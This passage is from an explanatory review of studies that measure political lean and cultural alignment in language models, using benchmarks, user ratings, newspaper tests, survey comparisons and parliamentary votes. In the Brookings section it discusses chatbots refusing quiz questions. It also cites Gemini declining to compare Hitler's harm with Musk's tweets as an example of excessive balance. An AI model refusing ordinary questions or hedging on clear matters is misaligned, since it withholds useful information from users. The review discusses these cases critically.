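Neutral texts also complicate the comparison, because they count as 0 for a model, whereas the voters had to answer yes or no. A model that always wrote balanced texts would appear closer to whichever party was more divided, just as an evenly split model appeared to resemble moderates in OpinionQA. This cannot explain the result on same-sex marriage, where almost all the texts took one side, but it could affect issues on which the models usually hedged or stayed neutral.

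### A thousand templates, one wording of the issue

*IssueBench* is much less sensitive than the Political Compass Test to a change of introductory phrase, because it averages over 1,000 requests. To see how many templates they needed, Röttger and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets. With only 250 templates, the divergence from the full set's results was about 0.001, less than the difference between two models from the same family. Another researcher who drew different templates from the same pool would therefore get almost the same result.

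Even a repeatable average may not predict what a particular user will receive. If a model always opposed the death penalty in essays and always stayed neutral in songs, its average would describe neither. *IssueBench* could reveal such differences, but the researchers left the variation between templates for later work. The average also gives each distinct template equal weight, however many people made that request, and it leaves out requests to rewrite a user's own text. Rewriting carries a different risk, that the model will reverse the writer's position, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured how often this happened when models rewrote people's posts.

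Adding more templates also cannot correct a slant in the name of the issue. Each neutral prompt on an issue contains the same phrase, so any slant in that phrase affects all 1,000 texts, and averaging does not remove it. Chalkidis tested this problem on six topics by comparing templates that contained his own neutral phrases with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users. Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person was to type them. They ranked Claude's prompts level with genuine messages and the templates below both.

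On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's replies to neutral templates averaged 0.48 from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for replies to Claude's neutral prompts. The gap was largest for climate change and the war in Ukraine. In writing tasks, the templates produced a lean of 1.56 towards urgent climate action and 1.36 towards Ukraine, while Claude's prompts produced 0.06 and 0.02. Chalkidis attributes the gap to the phrases used in the templates. For instance, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" already implies who is at fault.

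These results weaken the claim that a lean under a neutral template comes entirely from the model, but they do not show that *IssueBench* exaggerates every stance sevenfold. Chalkidis wrote his own phrases, and two of the six topics accounted for 85 per cent of the difference between the methods. Claude's prompts could also understate a model's lean. Claude was instructed to make the neutral prompts even-handed, and that wording may encourage a more balanced reply than a plain request such as "write an essay about climate change".

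### PoliticsBench and newer models

Newer models still often lean left in open-ended tests. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how Americans judged answers on contentious issues, found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's default answers did not, but other answers could have won more approval.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses role-play instead of essays. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, in 20 scenarios, each with four stages. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime falls, but the character receives a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the cameras wrongly flag the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes the character's private thoughts and a response.

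Three other language model runs judged the replies, scoring them from 0 to 20 on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. Khetan and Khetan subtracted 10 from each trait score, multiplied the result by a weight that was positive for traits they classed as left-wing and negative for those they classed as right-wing, and added up the results. The total can range from −100 (furthest right) to 100 (furthest left). Seven models averaged between 24.8 and 38.6. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from 0, although the paper elsewhere gives its score as −17.8 and −22.7.

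The judges gave a deliberately balanced reply a score of 15.5 rather than zero, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 24.8 is only about 9 points to the left of a balanced answer. The choice of traits helps explain the balanced reply's score. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so a cautious reply earns points for the left whatever policy it supports. In the paper's breakdown by trait, these two contribute about 6.7 of Claude's 27.6 points and −7.7 of Grok's −17.8, so some of the gap between the two models reflects how sure they sound.

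The models took firmer positions in role-play. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judges rated their commitment to a stance at 3.1 when they answered a direct question and 4.5 on average during the scenarios. The political scores barely moved from the first stage to the last, but paraphrasing the scenario changed the trait scores more in later stages than in earlier ones. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a model's tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

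The models' decisions in particular scenarios did not always match their overall scores. Seven of the eight leaned left overall, but none supported teaching gender theory to elementary school pupils. All eight supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk. GPT supported a $25 minimum wage, while Claude, Grok and one of the two Qwen models opposed it.

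## How American users and reporters rate chatbot answers

*IssueBench* used a language model to judge answers, and the Political Compass Test scores them with secret weights. In spring 2025 Hall, Westwood and Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers. Each person made 18 judgements, for a total of 180,126. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put the questions to newer models and had a reporter sort the answers.

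### How paired judgements become a slant score

The questions offered a choice of two policies. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one about whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it was. Others were about tariffs, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and gun control. The researchers wanted questions that ordinary users might type, and they added some that respondents had suggested.

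Respondents compared two answers without knowing which models had written them, as the Polarization Research Lab explains in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then which way the bias went, as Grimmer describes in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. A model's score is the average of these evaluations, according to Hall in *AI's Political Architecture*.

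OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro −0.02, where a negative number means a slant towards Democrats. The scores are presumably averages of judgements coded as −1 for a slant towards Democrats, +1 for one towards Republicans and 0 for neither. If so, raters who saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers outnumbered those who saw a Republican one by 17 percentage points. As with *IssueBench*'s scores, different mixtures give the same figure. The model would score −0.17 if 17 per cent of raters saw a Democratic slant and the rest saw none, but also if most saw a slant and disagreed about its direction, with 50 per cent seeing a Democratic one and 33 per cent a Republican one.

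Slants on different topics can also cancel out, as they can on the Political Compass Test. Raters saw a slant towards Democrats in o3's answers on 27 of 30 topics and no slant on the other three. In Gemini's answers, they saw a slant towards Democrats on six topics, a slant towards Republicans on three, and no slant on 21.

Showing answers in pairs lets raters compare them directly, and hiding the names stops raters from judging the company. But pairing also makes each judgement depend on the other answer. A mildly left-leaning answer may look neutral next to a strongly left-leaning one, so the scores are more reliable for ranking models than for determining which are neutral.

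### What Democrats and Republicans saw

Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a smaller one in seven of the eight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased answers.

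Averaged across all raters, the slants of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral. Democrats saw a slant in seven companies' models, which must include at least one of these two, so the counts by party may include slants small enough to be due to chance. The same caveat probably applies to Grimmer's remark to Fox Business that every model leaned at least slightly left.

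The Democrats' judgements are stronger evidence of a left-leaning slant, because a Democrat who reports one is saying that the answer favours their own side, whereas a Republican may simply disagree with the answer.

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer repeated the exercise with the main models available by late summer 2025. Raters again saw a noticeable left-wing slant in all of them except Gemini. This time xAI's Grok had the strongest slant, and Democratic raters saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. Individual answers could still lean right. Raters saw the answer from Amazon's Nova on whether to abolish the death penalty as fairly far to the right.

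### Asking for neutrality

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", and respondents saw less slant in them. They also rated these answers as better and said they were more likely to consider using the model. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

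The study also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This is weaker evidence that people like neutral answers than the experiment is, because the same people judged both slant and quality, and some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it. In the experiment, the researchers used the instruction to change the answers themselves. Still, the cautious vocabulary may explain much of the effect, and an answer with the same conclusion and a few more signs of hesitation might have got a similar rating.

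In response to the study, OpenAI told Fox Business that it designed ChatGPT to help people learn, not to push particular viewpoints. It added that users can customise ChatGPT and that its published rules for the model's behaviour call for an objective point of view on political questions. The researchers replied that they had measured how default answers look to users, not what companies intend. A rule requiring objectivity also does not show that the model follows it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* later put the share of biased answers below 0.01 per cent, but Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges. His team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings.

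### The Washington Post's short answers

*The Washington Post* tested six models, asking each question five times. It told them to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and the reporter recorded whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

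| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the remaining 93 per cent, and Claude in the remaining 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 once gave only right-leaning arguments. Grok did so more often than any other model, including on transgender rights, but it still gave one-sided answers for the left more often than for the right. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social media platform Gab, also gave one-sided answers for the left more often, although Gab says it built the model on conservative principles.

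The percentages are consistent with each question receiving one overall label, so GPT-5.5's 80 per cent is 24 of the 30 questions and Gemini's 7 per cent is two. Some questions had a right-leaning option that few conservatives would choose. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy.

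### Testing the 30-word limit

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the *Post*'s instructions, GPT-5.5's results were similar to the published ones, and Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 38 per cent of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored the repeat, gave the same label as the newspaper in 178 of 180 cases.

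The results changed greatly once the instructions did. The table gives the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Repeat, no word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Repeat, no added instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Repeat, no added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

Removing the word limit made a large difference, but for GPT-5.5 the other instructions mattered even more. One of them told the model not to give "the essay" a title. In further trials, this instruction seemed to have more effect than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" leads the model to argue for one side. However, the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

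For the last row, the analysis kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging from the published percentages, 19 of the 30 questions met this test, and the 11 excluded fringe questions accounted for about 36 of the 51 one-sided left answers GPT-5.5 gave without added instructions, and all 14 of Claude's. Rejecting wars of conquest, for example, is weak evidence of a left-wing slant if most Republicans also reject them.

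The 30-word limit can explain why a model gives only one side, but not why it nearly always gives the same side. In the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 left out the right-leaning side on 24 of the 30 questions and the left-leaning side on one. Only 11 of the questions were fringe, so it gave only left-leaning arguments on at least 13 of the 19 mainstream ones. For Claude, the same calculation gives a minimum of two. Gemini gave both sides on 28 of the 30 questions, so balance was possible within the limit.

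The 80 per cent figure therefore fairly describes GPT-5.5's very short answers but is a poor guide to its usual ones. Claude's 43 per cent may reflect the fringe questions more than a partisan lean.

A reader commenting on the replication pointed out that counting sides would miss a model that mentions both sides every time but always recommends the left-wing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 therefore rescored the answers for any preference. The percentages here cover the 19 mainstream questions. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6 per cent of its answers, although only 21.1 per cent failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. The judges placed 67.4 per cent of its answers left of centre overall, but only 10.5 per cent solidly on the left. Claude showed some preference for the left in 29.5 per cent, and the judges considered 81.1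 per cent of its answers even-handed overall.

These scores suggest that GPT-5.5 has a mild but frequent lean that can't be detected by counting the sides presented. They are less reliable than the results in the table above because the judges came from the same two companies as the models they judged. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the *Post*'s labels shows that it can recognise whether both sides are present, but judging a slant in emphasis is much harder. Hall's warning about using models to judge slant also applies here.

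The replication also concludes that models are becoming more even-handed, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than their 2024 predecessors. Another reader reported that GPT-5.6 was then the furthest left of any model on both axes of the Political Compass Test, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. Both may be correct, since the replication used full answers and the Political Compass Test uses forced choices.

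### Two quizzes and seven chatbots

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examined whether chatbots had moved right as the federal government did. In autumn 2025, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts people into types, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They used the prompts from Rozado's earlier survey so the results could be compared. They asked each question three times in new chats and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused to choose, they repeated the demand up to five times.

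Among the mainstream chatbots that answered, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and only on the compass; on Pew's quiz, it was classed as an "establishment liberal". A *New York Times* analysis cited by Brookings found the July 2025 version of Grok to the right of the May version on more than half of a set of political questions. Yet late that summer, Hall's raters saw more left-wing slant in Grok than in any other model. Grok's ranking evidently depends on the topics and on whether it is choosing quiz options or explaining itself.

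The results for Arya are even harder to reconcile. It gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, and Pew's quiz put it in the most right-wing category. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. Yet half of its answers to the *Post* contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model in the months between the tests, and some of the *Post*'s right-leaning options were extreme enough for a conservative to reject. Arya was also erratic. On 42.5 per cent of the questions, its three attempts did not all match, and it sometimes garbled the answer labels, as in "agreeStrongly".

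Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, scored left of centre on both quizzes, even though it cited a handful of conservative outlets in response to every question. Many of the citations had little to do with the question, so they could hardly have shaped the answer. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose search chatbot, and its developer appears to have changed little besides the sources it cites.

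Gemini refused every quiz question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Brookings treats refusal as a safeguard, and it does prevent a model from taking sides, but a user who wants to understand the minimum wage debate learns more from the two-sided answers that Gemini gave the *Post*. Because Gemini refused the quizzes, the evidence that it is balanced comes only from the public's ratings and the *Post*'s labels.

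### The argument over neutrality

These tests are based on the assumption that a good answer to a political question is one that readers see as unslanted or that gives both sides. Because readers can mistake accuracy for slant, Hall and his colleagues mostly chose questions on which people might agree about the facts but disagree about values. They plan to test questions with clear factual answers. Hall told Harrison that respondents might see bias in the tone of an answer presented as purely factual.

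Some of their 30 topics raise the problem. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans proudly cited it before Trump. A model that repeats this evidence now sounds left-leaning because a party changed its position. The Decoder objects more broadly to the *Post*'s test. It argues that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding arguments for them would mean treating established facts as optional.

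Too much balance can make an answer absurd. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall uses this case to argue that a model should present the competing views when a question depends on values, and say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. It is difficult to tell the two kinds of question apart, and Hall concedes that nobody will get this completely right at first.

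Hall told Harrison that giving both sides equal room may also favour the status quo. If an answer presents equally good cases for raising the minimum wage and for leaving it alone, a reader has no particular reason to want a change. The Fairness Doctrine, a precedent from American broadcasting, required licensed stations from 1949 to 1987 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that many stations avoided such issues to escape the obligation.

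This is a good reason not to call balance the absence of a position, though it does not show that balance helps conservatives. Keeping the minimum wage where it is suits the right, but the left prefers the status quo on another of the *Post*'s topics, whether to ban labour unions.

Drawing on a 2025 Stanford study, Brookings argues that true neutrality is unattainable because training text contains political biases, users bring their own political signals to a conversation, and a moderate position is itself political. It therefore rejects the demand for "ideological neutrality" in President Trump's executive order on which models federal agencies may buy. It recommends approximating neutrality instead, for example by presenting all reasonable viewpoints, labelling answers that take a side, or declining to answer.

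The argument is convincing against anyone who claims to have found a perfectly neutral model, but much less so against comparisons. Gemini's short answers gave both sides on 28 questions and GPT-5.5's did so on five, so we can tell that Gemini's were more balanced without an exact definition of neutrality. The argument also doesn't undermine the finding that Democrats and Republicans saw the same direction of slant on most topics, because that finding depends on what readers noticed, not on a theoretical midpoint.

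Hall raises the possibility of giving users a choice of models with different political views, so that no company dictates values to everyone, but he worries that people would then hear only what they already believe. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi (2026), *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, that companies should make clear which values their systems reflect. Hall would also like companies to keep adjusting their models to users' judgements, but surveys of 10,000 people cost too much to run regularly. He suggests surveying small groups and training a model to predict their ratings, though he says models could not yet do this accurately in 2025.

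## Which countries' opinions models resemble

Hall's raters, the iSideWith voters and OpinionQA's survey respondents were all Americans, but people use chatbots in most of the world. An answer midway between Democrats and Republicans may still be far from what most people in Jordan or Japan think. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries.

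### GlobalOpinionQA

The GlobalOpinionQA dataset contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the answers people gave in each country. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions, and the World Values Survey supplied the other 353. Most are about politics and policy, or about particular countries and regions. Others ask, for example, whether men make better business executives than women, or whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

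The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and compared it with each country's opinion distribution. The similarity between model m and country c is

S(m, c) = average over all questions of ( 1 − √JSD(Pₘ, P꜀) )

Pₘ and P꜀ are the two distributions, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *IssueBench* also used. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. If all the other respondents chose democracy, the model would score about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia on this question. Unlike OpinionQA's formula, this one does not depend on the order of the options.

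Durmus and colleagues tested only one model, an early Anthropic assistant. Its training text was mostly English, and most of the people who rated its answers were North American, although Anthropic had also trained it on written principles that called for non-American perspectives. When asked the pollsters' questions as written, it gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

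### Naming a country or translating the question

In the second condition, the model was asked how someone from a particular country would answer. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of people from that country.

Some of the answers look like stereotypes. About 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when the prompt named Russia, with an explanation that cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. For Russia, it gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5 per cent, although 42.1 per cent of Russians had chosen it. The model also wrote, with a reference to surveys of Turkish citizens, that Turks would mostly disagree that people are better off in a free market, but a majority of Turkish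 respondents had agreed.

For the third condition, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers did not come to resemble those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, for example, its answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Poor translation is unlikely to explain this, because native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

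The two methods produced different answers to a question about public calls for violent protest. Among Turkish respondents, 57 per cent thought the government should be able to prevent such statements. The model predicted this answer when the question was in English and named Turkey, but its answer favoured free speech when the question was in Turkish. Both answers make sense if the first prompt is a request to predict Turkish opinion and the second is the usual question in another language.

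Naming a country has also helped with other models. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that it narrowed the gap for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories when Tao and colleagues tried it on five OpenAI models in 2024.

### WEIRD populations

Psychologists call societies such as the United States, Canada and Australia WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The acronym began as a criticism of psychology for generalising about people from studies of these unusual populations. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of claims that language models respond like "humans".

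Researchers gave a GPT model the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from the model's.

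For each nation, the researchers then calculated how strongly the model's average answers correlated with people's average answers. They compared these correlations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The more culturally distant a nation was, the less the model resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how closely the model resembles different nations.

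Wealth and development predict resemblance at least as well. Resemblance correlated at 0.85 with both national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. We can't tell from these figures whether a model resembles Americans in particular or people in rich countries generally.

Even the country that a model most resembles may not resemble it closely. On two of the main patterns of variation in the survey data, the GPT model was an outlier relative to all the human populations.

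### Do the rankings survive a change of format?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of this apparent resemblance comes from the design of the test. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

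A shift of that size can easily change which country a model seems to match on a particular question. It casts less doubt on a ranking based on thousands of questions, because a preference for low numbers or early options should partly cancel out across them. It matters most for studies that use a few questions in a single format.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as its people.

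The comparison is probably less favorable to models than it sounds. GlobalOpinionQA records only national distributions, so the human answers were presumably averages, which tend to fall near the middle of the scale. A model that concentrates on one answer, as in OpinionQA, will be some distance from these averages, which may partly explain the high ratios.

An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues required the model to choose, it again ranked the countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. This is their clearest example of a misleading test format. They do not conclude that all such tests are invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

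Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They put ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to 12 models and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis of this map runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation. For each model and question they calculated

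noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between real countries. But all ten models that the researchers could place, including four from Chinese developers, fell in the self-expression half under neutral instructions. (The other two refused too many questions.)

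These results are compatible because the ratio shows whether the questions can distinguish one model from another. If all the models lean towards Western values to a similar degree, they differ little from one another and the ratio is high, even though the lean is real. We can therefore say with some confidence that these models gave Western-leaning answers, but not that one is closer to Sweden and another to Canada.

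### Newer models

More recent tests still find that models default to Western opinions, with exceptions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries and found that five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were close to Iran. This is hard to explain by the amount of Iranian text on the internet and may be an example of the noise that Nguyen and Ahmad describe.

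The best recent evidence on naming a country in the prompt comes from Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured the gap between each answer and the relevant population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculated how much each change to the prompt reduced that gap compared with asking the unmodified question in English. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

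| Model | Translation only | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How would someone from X answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than a persona. It reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the models gave only one answer per question.

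The predictions improved most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and least on trust in institutions and democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported and overestimated trust in India. Gains were also small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default answers needed less correction.

Translation changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on the same scale, but on average it hardly brought them closer to those of the language's speakers. This may explain why studies disagree about the effect of language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with language but remained closest to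 those of WEIRD countries. Lim and Röttger found that Chinese prompts made models more favourable to China, but did not test whether the models then resembled the Chinese public.

The newest models estimate a population's answers quite well when they are explicitly asked to and the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus what percentage of people would choose each option, then compared the estimates with surveys from 40 countries on a version of the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre, so without a country's name the models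 did worse than if they had always guessed the centre.

Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia (Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan), and three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression. The estimates were also often out of date, and on average best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the models captured only 45 to 68 per cent of the typical change.

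### Chinese models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people, as they should if developers simply passed on their own country's values. The study gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. It compared each model's pattern of ratings with those of individual Chinese and American respondents, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relationship.

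On the World Values Survey questions, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Prompting a model in the respondent's language and giving it a persona of the respondent's nationality each raised similarity by about 0.04. Five models refused some of the questions, so the main comparison covers 15 of the 20 models.

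A few subjects account for much of the difference. Compared with Chinese respondents, the models and the Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. The moral questionnaire is a less convincing test of nationality, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But the models' tilt towards Americans was much larger.

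Other comparisons of Chinese models have had mixed results. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a survey of cultural values by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and found that two DeepSeek models' answers stayed close to those of the United States, even with Chinese prompts or instructions to reflect China. The answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did move towards China's. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen closely matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek resembled the American models in its low acceptance of hierarchy. That study used debate statements instead of survey questions, which may be why its conclusion about Qwen differs from that of Haslett and colleagues.

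A model can also resemble different countries on different subjects. Qwen wrote favourably about China's political system in *IssueBench*, yet it was closer to Americans on private morality. Chinese regulations require models to reflect "socialist core values", but a developer could satisfy censors on questions about the state without changing its model's answers about divorce.

### Governments instead of publics

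Comparing models with countries by their votes on United Nations resolutions produces a very different ranking. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly had adopted since 1946 without a unanimous vote. The models had to vote for or against each resolution or abstain, and Chupilkin used a statistical method to place them on the same scale as the states that had voted. For the years since 2001, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to Russia than to any other permanent member of the Security Council. DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four models were furthest from the United States.

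This is poor evidence that the models sympathise with Russia. Every resolution in the set had passed, so support was always the majority position. In 2020, for instance, all four models and 187 states, including Russia and China, supported a resolution on the right to food that the United States opposed. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, compared with 92.6 per cent for Mexico and 87.5 per cent for Brazil. A tendency to agree with well-meaning text would produce much the same result. The votes also record the decisions of governments, so a model can disagree with American diplomats about a resolution and still answer a survey much as the American public does.

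## Comparing models with political parties and legislators

In the United States, comparing a model with the main parties shows only which of the two it is closer to. Röttger and colleagues found in *IssueBench* that every model they tested was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters, but a model could get this result by sharing the Democrats' programme or by being just left of the midpoint between the two. Countries with eight or more parties in parliament allow a finer comparison. Their parliaments also publish how each party voted on thousands of proposals, so researchers can use those votes instead of a few dozen statements written for a quiz.

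### Voting on parliamentary motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018 to 2024, and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary initiatives from 2016 to 2025. Motions often begin with arguments in their favour, so the researchers kept only the proposed action. They told each model to reply only "for" or "against", and also allowed abstention for Spain. The models were small or old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one model specialised in Norwegian, and one specialised in Spanish.

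The simplest way to match a model with a party is to count how often they voted the same way.

| Parliament | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

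In all three countries, the models, including the specialized Norwegian and Spanish models, voted most like left-wing parties and least like right-wing ones.

As with the United Nations resolutions, agreement also depends on how often a model votes yes. If one party supports 70 per cent of motions and another 40 per cent, a model that voted for every motion would agree with the first party far more often, regardless of their content. The four Dutch parties with the highest agreement were in opposition throughout the period, and opposition parties tend to support motions that demand more of the government, which could explain some of their lead. But the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy were also in opposition for most or all of that time and had the lowest agreement, which suggests that the content of the motions mattered too.

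### Placing models on an expert scale

Chen and colleagues also wanted to show models and parties on one map, so they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists score European parties from 0 to 10 on two scales. One scale runs from the economic left to the economic right. The other, called GAL–TAN, runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist" and covers subjects such as immigration and civil liberties.

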